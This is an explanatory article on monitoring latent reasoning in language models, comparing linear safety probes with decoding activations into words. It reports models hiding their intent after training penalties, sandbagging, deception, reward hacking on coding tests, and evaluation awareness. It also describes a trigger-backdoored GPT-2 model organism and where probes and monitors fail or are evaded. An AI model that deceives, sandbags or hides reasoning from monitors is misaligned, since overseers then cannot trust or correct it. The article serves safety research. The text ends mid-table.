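# Targeted safety probes versus full translation for monitoring latent reasoning

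## What is latent reasoning, and what can a monitor read in it?

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a language model does in its hidden vectors without writing it out as text. Most language models in use today write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers run automated monitors over that text to look for deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour. When a model reasons latently, these monitors have only lists of numbers to work with. Two kinds of tool might help. A targeted safety probe checks each vector for one kind of dangerous content, such as deception or harmful intent, and ignores everything else. Full translation tries to put the whole vector into words. Neither is a ready replacement for readable text, and they differ in what they miss, how often they raise false alarms and how much compute they need to run on every vector.

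### Activations, layers and the written chain of thought

The standard language model, the transformer, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each input token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, around 100 in a modern frontier model according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and passes the revised vector to the next layer. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. The model multiplies the top layer's last activation by an output matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score. It then picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and runs again.

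A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it has to produce a token. Models usually get around this limit with a chain of thought, in which they write down intermediate results that become part of their next input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information inside a transformer only moves upward through the layers. A result from near the top can get back to the bottom only as a written token, so any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text somewhere. The tokens could in principle carry a private code, but models that have learned from human writing tend to use them much as people do.

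The case for chain-of-thought monitoring rests on models writing their reasoning down. They need to do so on hard tasks and often do so on easier ones, though that habit is less reliable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a separate language model that read the chains of thought of models in training and caught them subverting coding tests, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. The models often stated their intent plainly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". When OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

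Nobody in this debate claims that a chain of thought shows all of a model's reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it can look benign while the incriminating part stays in the activations, and that some dangerous acts need little reasoning at all. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5.5, a model that reasons in text, completes half of the tasks that take a person about three minutes when it is not allowed to write any reasoning. For frontier models, the task length they can handle this way doubles roughly every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691 days). Text-reasoning models therefore already do some of their reasoning without writing it down, and latent reasoning increases the share that a monitor cannot read.

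### Coconut, CODI and Huginn

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the simplest version, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"). An ordinary model converts its top activation into a token, then converts the token into a vector for the next run. Coconut skips both conversions and uses the top activation as the next input. The sequence becomes the prompt, then vectors z1 to zL, called latent steps, then the answer in text. The model computes each latent step from the prompt and all earlier latent steps. One marker comes before the latent steps and another comes after them. Researchers usually set L to a constant.

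Coconut learns this in stages, starting with training on ordinary written solutions. At stage k, the researchers replace the first k written steps with latent steps (two for each written step in the arithmetic experiments, up to six in all) and score the model only on the remaining text. This matters for translation because the training rewards a latent step for helping to predict later text, but does not require it to encode the written step it replaced. The stages were also essential, since a model that went directly to the final stage did no better on arithmetic than one with no reasoning steps.

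CODI reaches much the same behaviour by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own better-informed output. In the method of Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, a single model plays both teacher and student. As teacher it learns to write the full chain of thought and the answer; as student it produces six latent steps and then the answer. The training loss has three parts:

L = α·L_teacher + β·L_student + γ·L_KD

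The first two measure errors in the text that each role produces. The third, L_KD, is the average absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's activations across all layers, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". The idea is that the teacher's activations at that colon carry information from its written reasoning, and the student has to produce similar activations without writing any reasoning. CODI also passes each latent step through a small extra network before feeding it back.

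A recurrent-depth model, also known as a looped transformer, runs a block of its layers repeatedly before producing each token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built Huginn from three groups of layers: a prelude P, a core block R and a coda C. For an input x, the prelude computes e = P(x). The core starts from a random state s0 and computes si = R(e, si−1) for r rounds, and the coda turns the last state into scores for the next token. Huginn has only 8 layers, but running its four-layer core for 32 rounds gives it an effective depth of 132. The hidden work happens before each token rather than in a separate stretch between prompt and answer. It is unclear how much of this work is reasoning. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of structured hidden steps when Huginn did arithmetic, though it did not rule them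 out, and the model scored considerably higher when it could write out its working.

A word problem from *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) illustrates the difference. Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku. How long does she take to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus?

| Model | Between question and answer | What a text monitor can read |
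|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | Three written equations | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, and the answer 70 |
| Coconut | Six latent steps | The answer 70 |
| CODI | Six latent steps | The answer 70 |
| Huginn, answering directly | Repeated rounds of the core block | The answer 70 |

If Huginn writes out its working, a text monitor can read the equations but not the rounds of computation behind each token. With Coconut and CODI, the monitor can't recover the equations this way. If one of the six steps had encoded a plan to misreport the total, the monitor would still have seen only a number.

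### Why developers want it

Much of latent reasoning's appeal is speed. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain of thought are there for fluency, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on each of them as on the few that matter. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, their Coconut model (built on GPT-2) scored 34.1% with an average of 8.2 tokens, counting latent steps. The version that reasoned in text scored 42.9% with 25 tokens, and a version that answered immediately scored 16.5%. CODI nearly matched written reasoning on GPT-2, scoring 43.7% against 44.1% at about 2.7 times the speed. On the larger Llama-3.2-1B, the gap was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%.

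Latent reasoning is also attractive because a vector might represent several candidate steps at once, whereas a written token commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues' Coconut scored 97.0% on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require finding a path through a web of "every X is a Y" statements, against 77.5% for written reasoning. They interpret its latent steps as a search along many branches at once. Geiping and colleagues hope latent reasoning can also capture thinking that can't be put into words, such as spatial thinking, and add that a looped model needs no specially written demonstrations.

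The search interpretation has not held up well. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent stretch short and found that the models gave almost the same answers to logic puzzles even with no latent steps. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, got the same result on logic puzzles for Coconut on GPT-2. Removing the latent steps lowered accuracy only from 98.0% to 97.8% on those puzzles, but from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The latent steps therefore matter for some tasks, but a monitor cannot assume that they contain the reasoning behind every answer.

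Each extra round of looping requires another full pass through the shared block. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), the standard way of caching past computation also makes memory use grow with the number of rounds.

### Does any deployed model reason this way?

As of November 2026, no public evidence establishes that a deployed frontier model replaces its written reasoning with a chain of continuous vectors. The closest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Hashim (2026), *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, *The Information* cited one anonymous source in reporting that Astra uses recurrent depth. OpenAI responded that Astra is not a "neuralese" model, meaning one that reasons in a form people cannot reliably read. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the recurrence but said that the depth of Astra's computation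 is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

Later accounts lean towards some architectural change but don't settle the details. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as a rumour a week after the first reports. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* stated that OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models compute for longer before each chain-of-thought token. Mint's opinion piece *Caution* quotes OpenAI as saying that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Using proxies it calls imperfect, it also concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their text as they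 scale.

If the reports are right, Astra belongs with Huginn rather than Coconut, and it uses the technique sparingly. Huginn's loop multiplies its depth about sixteenfold, whereas Astra's depth is at most twice GPT-4's by Pachocki's figure, which outsiders cannot check. Astra also still writes a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of how much serial computation a model can do without writing anything out, to support its call for companies to disclose this aspect of their architectures.

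The models that certainly do reason in latent steps are much smaller by comparison. The Coconut and CODI experiments above use GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion. Huginn has 3.5 billion. Their tasks are school arithmetic and artificial logic puzzles, which differ greatly from the sabotage and deception that a safety monitor is meant to detect.

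### Probes and decoders

A linear probe is the narrow tool, producing one score for one property. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights are learned from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements. On Carmen's problem, a good deception probe would return six low scores, one per latent step, and no information about crosswords. This output is easy to act on, but somebody has to name the danger in advance and find examples of it. A harmful plan of a kind that no probe covers can occur without raising any score.

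A decoder is any method that turns an activation into words, and full translation means using one to put the whole content of every latent step into words. The simplest decoder, the logit lens, applies the model's own output matrix to a latent step and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to Coconut on Carmen's problem, and 30, 40 and 70 topped three of the lists, in that order, while formatting symbols topped the rest. More elaborate decoders are language models that describe an activation in sentences. One of these, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, pairs a model that describes an activation with another that rebuilds the activation from the description. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports what it produced for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that reasons in text, during a staged blackmail test. The written reasoning never mentioned a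 test, but the decoded activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody had to train a detector for that suspicion. But a fluent sentence may be a confabulation, a specific claim that is false or that the activation does not support. Even an accurate readout can mislead about what drives the answer. Aswal and colleagues recovered similar arithmetic traces from control models that had no latent recurrence.

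### Counting a monitor's mistakes

Comparing the two tools requires a few standard measures. Suppose that a monitor checks 1,000 reasoning chains, of which 50 are harmful, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 19 out of 950, or 2%. Because harmless cases are far more common, even this low rate makes 19 of the 59 flags false alarms, nearly a third. Lowering the threshold flags more harmful cases but also more harmless ones, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

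AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 chains above contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 would rank 45,125 of them correctly. Because AUROC includes thresholds that would flag half of all harmless traffic, a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false-positive rates that a monitor needs when it checks every latent step.

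## How does a linear probe detect one kind of dangerous content?

When a language model lies or handles a harmful request, its activations often shift in a fairly consistent direction. A linear probe measures how far a new activation lies in that direction. The calculation is simple, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the labelled examples of dangerous and harmless content. The probe will learn any difference that reliably separates the two sets, even if it isn't the danger the researchers meant to detect. Researchers developed the probes described here on models that reason in text or answer directly, so the accuracy figures may not hold for latent steps.

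### From examples to weights

The first step is to collect two sets of examples that differ in one property and, ideally, nothing else. For deception, researchers often use pairs of instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). One instruction tells the model to "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each instruction, the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's reply, for instance that the blue whale is the largest mammal. They discard the activations from the reply's last five tokens, where the statement becomes recognisably true or false, which leaves examples that differ only in the instruction.

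Next, the researchers run the model on every example and record its activations at one layer. Middle layers usually work best. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found that deception probes performed near chance in early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly. Researchers often try several layers and keep the best one.

The third step is to find the weights. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation h belongs to the dangerous set as

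p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts both to minimise the sum of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over all examples, where y is 1 for dangerous examples and 0 for harmless ones. A confident wrong answer adds a large amount to this sum. The other common method, difference of means, sets w to the average dangerous activation minus the average harmless one, without any such fitting.

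A toy example, with activations of three entries instead of thousands, illustrates the second method. Two deceptive examples have the activations (2, 0, 1) and (4, 2, 1), and two honest ones have (0, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 2). The averages are (3, 1, 1) for the deceptive examples and (1, 2, 1) for the honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the deceptive one gives w = (2, −1, 0). Setting b = −2.5 gives the point halfway between the averages a score of zero, which corresponds to p = 0.5.

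| Activation | Label | w·h + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 1) | Deceptive | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| (4, 2, 1) | Deceptive | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| (0, 2, 0) | Honest | −4.5 | 0.01 |
| (2, 2, 2) | Honest | −0.5 | 0.38 |

A new activation (3, 1, 5) has a score of 6 − 1 + 0 − 2.5 = 2.5, so p is 0.92. Its third entry is far larger than any in the training examples but has a weight of zero, so the score would be the same even if that entry encoded a plan to steal a password.

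The p in this example is only a rescaled score, because the difference-of-means method doesn't fit p to real frequencies. Logistic regression does fit p to the labels, but since a flat boundary separates the four points perfectly, it could keep reducing its error by making the weights larger without limit. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, which matters even more when an activation has thousands of entries and the training set has only a few hundred examples.

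### From token scores to an alarm

A response has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the monitor has to combine many scores into one. Suppose nine tokens of a ten-token response score −3 and one scores +4. The mean is −2.3 (p = 0.09), which looks harmless, while the maximum is +4 (p = 0.98), which looks dangerous. Taking the mean dilutes a brief signal, but taking the maximum lets a single stray token set off an alarm.

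There are compromises. A rolling mean averages the scores within a short window and takes the highest window. An exponential moving average updates a running score at every token:

EMA_j = α·s_j + (1 − α)·EMA_(j−1)

where s_j is the score of token j. With α = 0.5, the setting that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, adopt from earlier work, the running score in the ten-token reply peaks at about 0.5. One high token then barely crosses zero, and two in a row would do so clearly.

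The last step is to set a threshold. The simplest way is to run the probe on harmless traffic and pick the score that only a chosen share of it, say 1%, exceeds. This fixes the false-positive rate on that kind of traffic, but not the recall. Kramár and colleagues instead minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data. The false-positive rate on ordinary prompts has a weight of 50, the rate of missed attacks 5, and the false-positive rate on harmless security questions that resemble attacks 2. The weights reflect how rare real attacks are.

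Research papers often choose a threshold using Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. A threshold with 90% recall and 15% false positives (J = 0.75) scores higher than one with 70% recall and 1% false positives (J = 0.69). Youden's J is reasonable for testing whether a model represents something, but a monitor for mostly harmless traffic would need the second threshold.

### Deception

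Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on simple facts under honest and deceptive instructions, but it also worked in much more complex situations. According to Natarajan and colleagues, it reached an AUROC above 0.96 on tests in which a model concealed insider trading or sandbagged (deliberately underperformed on an evaluation). It also sometimes flagged completely honest responses. Follow-up work found that such probes often react to fiction and role-play, and may partly be separating factual recall from creative writing.

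The toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the third entry of the activation encodes whether a text is fiction, and many of the deceptive examples are stories, which raises their average to (3, 1, 3). The difference of means is now (2, −1, 2), and b becomes −6.5. This probe gives an honest short story with the activation (1, 2, 5) a p of 0.97, compared with 0.08 from the original probe. The new probe still separates its training examples well, so checking their scores would not reveal the problem.

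Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tested the probe on ten deception datasets. AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with a mean of 0.689. The probe did best when the model had explicit instructions to lie. On sandbagging, where the original probe had done well, it scored only 0.518. The worst result came from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. In one scenario, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX, which the probe flagged as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag honest answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

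They then trained 2,000 probes to find out what makes a good one. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7% and the choice of factual statements 2.5%. So they wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truth. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation data, raised the mean AUROC only to 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

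The higher figure depends on hindsight, since the researchers chose after seeing each dataset's results. A fairer test used artificial datasets in which they knew the kind of deception in advance. The matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases but ranked among the top three in only 8. Knowing what kind of lie to expect therefore helps, but the categories people use for lies don't correspond closely to directions in the activations. Probes trained on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently contained enough information to separate the lies, and the generic training examples had led the probe to learn the wrong direction.

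### Harmful requests

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Security experts wrote and labelled attack prompts, such as a question about how to carry out an SQL injection. The harmless examples included ordinary traffic and "hard negatives", legitimate questions that look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. The test prompts came from different distributions from the training and validation prompts so that the results would better predict performance in real use.

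The table compares a linear probe that averages over tokens, the nonlinear probe that the team selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself when prompted to classify the request. The selected probe passes each activation through a small neural network, takes a weighted average within windows of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average.

| Short prompts | Attacks missed | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
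|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 1.05% | 11.4% |
| Selected probe | 8.6% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 0.3% | 14.1% |

On short prompts, even the linear probe is not far behind a full language model, and the selected probe roughly matches the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The gap is wider when people try to evade the monitor. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attack requests as parts of a story, the linear probe missed 47.6% of them, the selected probe 42.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 20.7%. A staged monitor that passed uncertain cases from the probe to a language model had a lower overall error than either alone. The findings informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

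These probes read the user's prompt, so the experiment provides limited evidence about hidden reasoning. Detecting a harmful plan that a model forms while working on a harmless request is a different problem, and a probe would need examples of such plans to learn from.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is harder to label because researchers know whether a prompt is a test but not whether the model has recognised it as one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses very simple pairs in which a prompt asks Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct whether it is aware of being evaluated, and the reply is either "(A)" for yes or "(B)" for no. To build the probe, the researchers subtracted the average activation at one answer from the average at the other. They swapped the letters across examples so that the probe could not simply learn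 to tell A from B. To score a new prompt, they averaged the probe's output over all tokens.

The researchers tested the probe on a dataset of testing and deployment contexts. It performed best at the 23rd of 80 layers, with an AUROC of 0.816. Random directions scored 0.517 and prompt length alone scored 0.584, so the probe had detected something more than length. However, the researchers chose both the layer and the threshold on this same dataset, so 0.816 somewhat overstates the probe's performance.

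Among prompts from existing deception tests, the probe classified 100% of the insider-trading prompts and 94.2% of the sandbagging prompts as test-like, but only 37.0% of those from a set called AI Liar. If the probe tracks whether the model recognises a test, the model recognises many safety tests as artificial. The probe also misclassified real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems, so it may partly be detecting prompt style.

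Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports probes on six open-weight models that separated benchmark prompts from real user prompts with a peak AUROC above 0.7. The models almost never mentioned being evaluated, and the correlation between the probe's score and what they wrote stayed below 0.19. A probe might therefore be useful for detecting a suspicion that a model doesn't write down. But we would also expect a low correlation if the probe had only learned to tell benchmarks from chat. The separation was already present in a base model, before any training as an assistant, which fits the second explanation. Adding the probe's direction to the activations made the models talk about evaluation more often, which suggests that the direction has at least some connection to the concept.

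Nguyen and colleagues had less success with a similar intervention. They instructed the model to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy by shifting its activations along the probe's direction. This recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%. The probe can apparently detect a distinction that the model does not use when it sandbags on instruction.

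### Running a probe at every token

A probe can also score each token as the model produces it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven models that reason in text, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Their probes used a model's activations on the prompt and chain of thought to predict whether its final response would be harmful. The probes use small non-linear networks and combine several layers, so the results show the benefit of repeated readings but not how well a strictly linear probe would perform.

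The probe's readings at individual tokens were very unstable. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score moved by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. A probe that read only the last token had a mean AUROC of 0.720. Averaging over the whole trace raised this to 0.913, and max-pooling raised it to 0.925. To follow the score over time without these swings, the researchers used a cumulative maximum. At each token, the probe receives the largest value that each hidden feature has reached so far. Its score can still go up or down because higher values of some features lower it.

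The resulting series of scores is a probe trajectory. A second classifier makes the final prediction from summary features of the trajectory, such as its average, its trend, its variability and the value it settles at. This helped most where the original probe was weak and added little where it already did well. Across 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the probe alone had an AUROC below 0.70 in 34, and the trajectory classifier raised the AUROC in those by 0.217 on average.

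Cases where the text gives a wrong impression are the most relevant to hidden reasoning. Depending on the model and dataset, 3% to 12% of the chains of thought did not match the harmfulness of the final response. In these cases, the ordinary probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% at a 5% false-positive rate, with no significant difference between them. Trajectories make a probe more robust to unfamiliar data, but there is little evidence so far that they expose reasoning the text conceals.

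Harm detection improved steadily as the classifier received more of the chain of thought, whereas predictions of errors in maths problems were nearly at their best after the first 5% of the chain. A Coconut or CODI chain would give the classifier six readings instead of hundreds or thousands, so it would have much less to summarise.

### When the data differ from the training examples

Changing the topic seems to reduce a probe's accuracy very little. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography, in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the probe may have learned the template. Results from Boxo and colleagues give some reason to suspect this. They asked Qwen models to argue for correct and incorrect answers to exam questions, and their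 deception probes performed at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. On models with 7 billion or more, the probes reached 70–80% accuracy, and above 90% on one with reasoning training. The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but the template more easily explains a perfect score on such a small model. The weaker results on small models also matter for latent reasoning, because the Coconut and CODI models are smaller still.

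Probes are also usually trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell, while a monitor mostly needs to catch lies it tells unprompted. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using scenarios that either told the model to deceive or only gave it an incentive to. A probe trained on instructed lies scored an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous lies, while a probe trained on spontaneous lies scored 0.981 on spontaneous lies and 0.999 on instructed ones. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works on more obvious cases.

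Those probes only had to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. Luikham trained probes on instructed examples to identify the type of lie as well. These probes labelled over 99% of honest answers correctly, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. Even a probe trained on spontaneous lies scored only 0.604 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had begun to answer.

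Probes fail worst when the reason for lying changes. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on general examples of deception and tested them on four other kinds, using the 24-billion-parameter model Mistral Small 3.1. Depending on the layer, logistic regression scored 0.76 or 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, 0.40 or 0.56 when it kept a user's gender secret, and 0.14 or 0.13 when it falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous.

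An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than chance, because the probe ranks the lie below the honest answer in 87% of pairs. At the default threshold, it caught at most 1% of these lies. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model represents such denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications, though they acknowledge that differences between the artificial training data and the test prompts probably contribute. Neither more complex classifiers nor training on a mix of lie types solved the problem. Probes trained and tested within each dataset scored far higher, at 0.94 and 0.95 on the hazardous-knowledge denials, but they had the advantage of reading the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

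A probe can fail because of context length even when the dangerous content stays the same. Kramár and colleagues placed attack requests inside prompts filled with code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

| Probe, trained without long prompts | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
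|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Selected non-linear probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

Averaging the token scores hides the attack among harmless code, just as it hid the single high-scoring token in the ten-token reply. Taking the highest moving average finds nearly every attack but flags three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The selected probe avoids most of both problems by changing how it scores and combines tokens. Training on long prompts also cut one non-linear probe's miss rate from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it took 22 times as much compute. Six latent steps would dilute a signal far less than long prompts do, though a looped model that writes long outputs could dilute it as much.

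### Choosing directions that transfer

If the information is present but the probe has learned the wrong direction, restricting which directions the probe can use might help. Boxo and colleagues trained a deception probe, deleted the direction it had found, trained another on what was left, and repeated the process. They found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Two probes can therefore perform equally well on the training data while relying on different signals, and only one of those signals may still be present in a new setting.

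Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for signals of deception that carry over to new situations. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on insider trading and sandbagging. They computed the training data's principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the top 100. Probes trained directly on the test data within these 100 directions did well, so the directions contained the information needed to detect deception.

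The researchers then tested how well a probe could do with the right subset of components. They added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved performance on labelled test-domain examples, but still fitted the weights on role-playing data alone. With 8 to 15 components, the probe performed nearly as well as one trained on the test domain. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did not help, which suggests that the original probe relied on surface features of role-play.

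A real monitor would not have labelled examples from the new domain. Yoo and Skapars therefore gave a language model the training texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, and asked it to describe the difference and rate how well that difference would generalise. They kept the 19 components that received the top rating in two separate runs.

| Test set | All directions | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with test labels |
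|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

Choosing components by their descriptions closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging, the test set least like the training data. On another insider-trading set, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room to improve. The results come from one model and one training set, and the researchers did not check whether the chosen components influence the model's behaviour. Like translation, the method uses descriptions in words, in this case to decide what a probe should measure. The researchers use those descriptions only once, when building the probe, and the finished monitor still computes a weighted sum.

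## Can probes detect harmful reasoning in latent steps?

The most direct evidence comes from *Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, 2026), which studies one small model organism, a model deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. The model reasons in latent steps, and Ramjee trained linear probes to recognise when that reasoning should be harmful. The probes did well at the first latent step (AUROC 0.951) and poorly at the sixth (0.651). A probe can therefore detect something in the latent steps that the model's output doesn't reveal. It is less clear that this is harmful reasoning, because every prompt the probe was meant to flag contained the same special token.

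### MoralChain and its two triggers

A model is unlikely to hide harmful intent when solving arithmetic problems, so Ramjee made a dataset of social situations called MoralChain. Its 12,000 scenarios come from an earlier collection, Moral Stories, and are split into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each scenario has a situation, an intention, a social norm, and one moral and one immoral action. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. In one scenario, Jack never repaid the $10,000 that a friend lent him to start a business. The moral reasoning ends with Jack giving the friend $12,000, and the immoral reasoning ends with Jack claiming he donated the money to charity.

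Ramjee trained GPT-2 in Coconut's stages, replacing each written reasoning step with two latent ones. In the last stage, ten latent steps lead directly to the action. Ramjee also added two trigger tokens to the vocabulary and placed them at the start of some prompts. The arming trigger, T, accompanies immoral reasoning. The release trigger, O, allows an immoral action only when T is also present.

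| Condition | Triggers | Reasoning in the training text | Action in the training text | Share of training data | Moral outputs when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | Moral | Moral | 40% | 94.2% |
| Control | O | Moral | Moral | 20% | 93.8% |
| Armed | T | Immoral | Moral | 20% | 91.7% |
| Release | T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 20% | 12.4% |

The last column shows how GPT-4o judged the model's outputs on all 1,000 test scenarios. With both triggers, 87.6% of outputs were immoral. In one scenario, Laurence has promised to attend his children's dance recital but had also planned to take his dogs to the park. In the model's outputs, he goes to the recital in the first three conditions and to the park in the fourth. A monitor that read only the output would find almost nothing wrong with the armed model. GPT-4o agreed with human-verified labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200,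 so the small differences between the first three conditions mean little.

Ramjee ran these tests with six latent steps because the conditions separated most clearly at that number. The share of release outputs that were still moral was 43.7% with two latent steps and 18.3% with ten.

Ramjee calls a latent chain armed if adding O to the prompt would make the output immoral. This labels hidden states without anyone having to interpret the vectors, but "immoral reasoning" then describes the text used in training, not something found in the latent steps. By the last stage, an armed example consists of a prompt with T, ten latent steps and a moral action, with no immoral text left to predict. Training still used examples from earlier stages 30% of the time, and these contained immoral written steps. But the model could write those steps using T from the prompt, without storing an immoral plan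 in the latent steps.

### Training on one pair of conditions, testing on another

Ramjee avoided training a probe on all the chains with T against all the chains without it, because the probe might simply learn to recognise the trigger tokens. Release and control chains lead to different actions, so a probe tested only on those chains might be predicting the action, which a monitor can read directly a moment later.

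Ramjee therefore trained each probe to separate release from control, then tested it on armed and baseline. O appears in both training conditions and in neither test condition, so it can't help the probe tell either pair apart. Both test conditions nearly always lead to moral actions, so a probe that does well on the test must be detecting something other than the coming action that release and armed chains share.

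Each latent step had its own logistic-regression probe, trained on 10,000 scenarios under each training condition and tested on 1,000 under each test condition.

| Latent step | AUROC, release vs control (training) | AUROC, armed vs baseline (transfer) | Transfer accuracy, main results | Transfer accuracy, from error counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.951 | 89.4% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 0.991 | 0.922 | 84.7% | 87.4% |
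| 3 | 0.987 | 0.874 | 78.3% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 0.978 | 0.803 | 71.2% | 80.6% |
| 5 | 0.962 | 0.724 | 64.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 0.943 | 0.651 | 58.3% | 74.0% |

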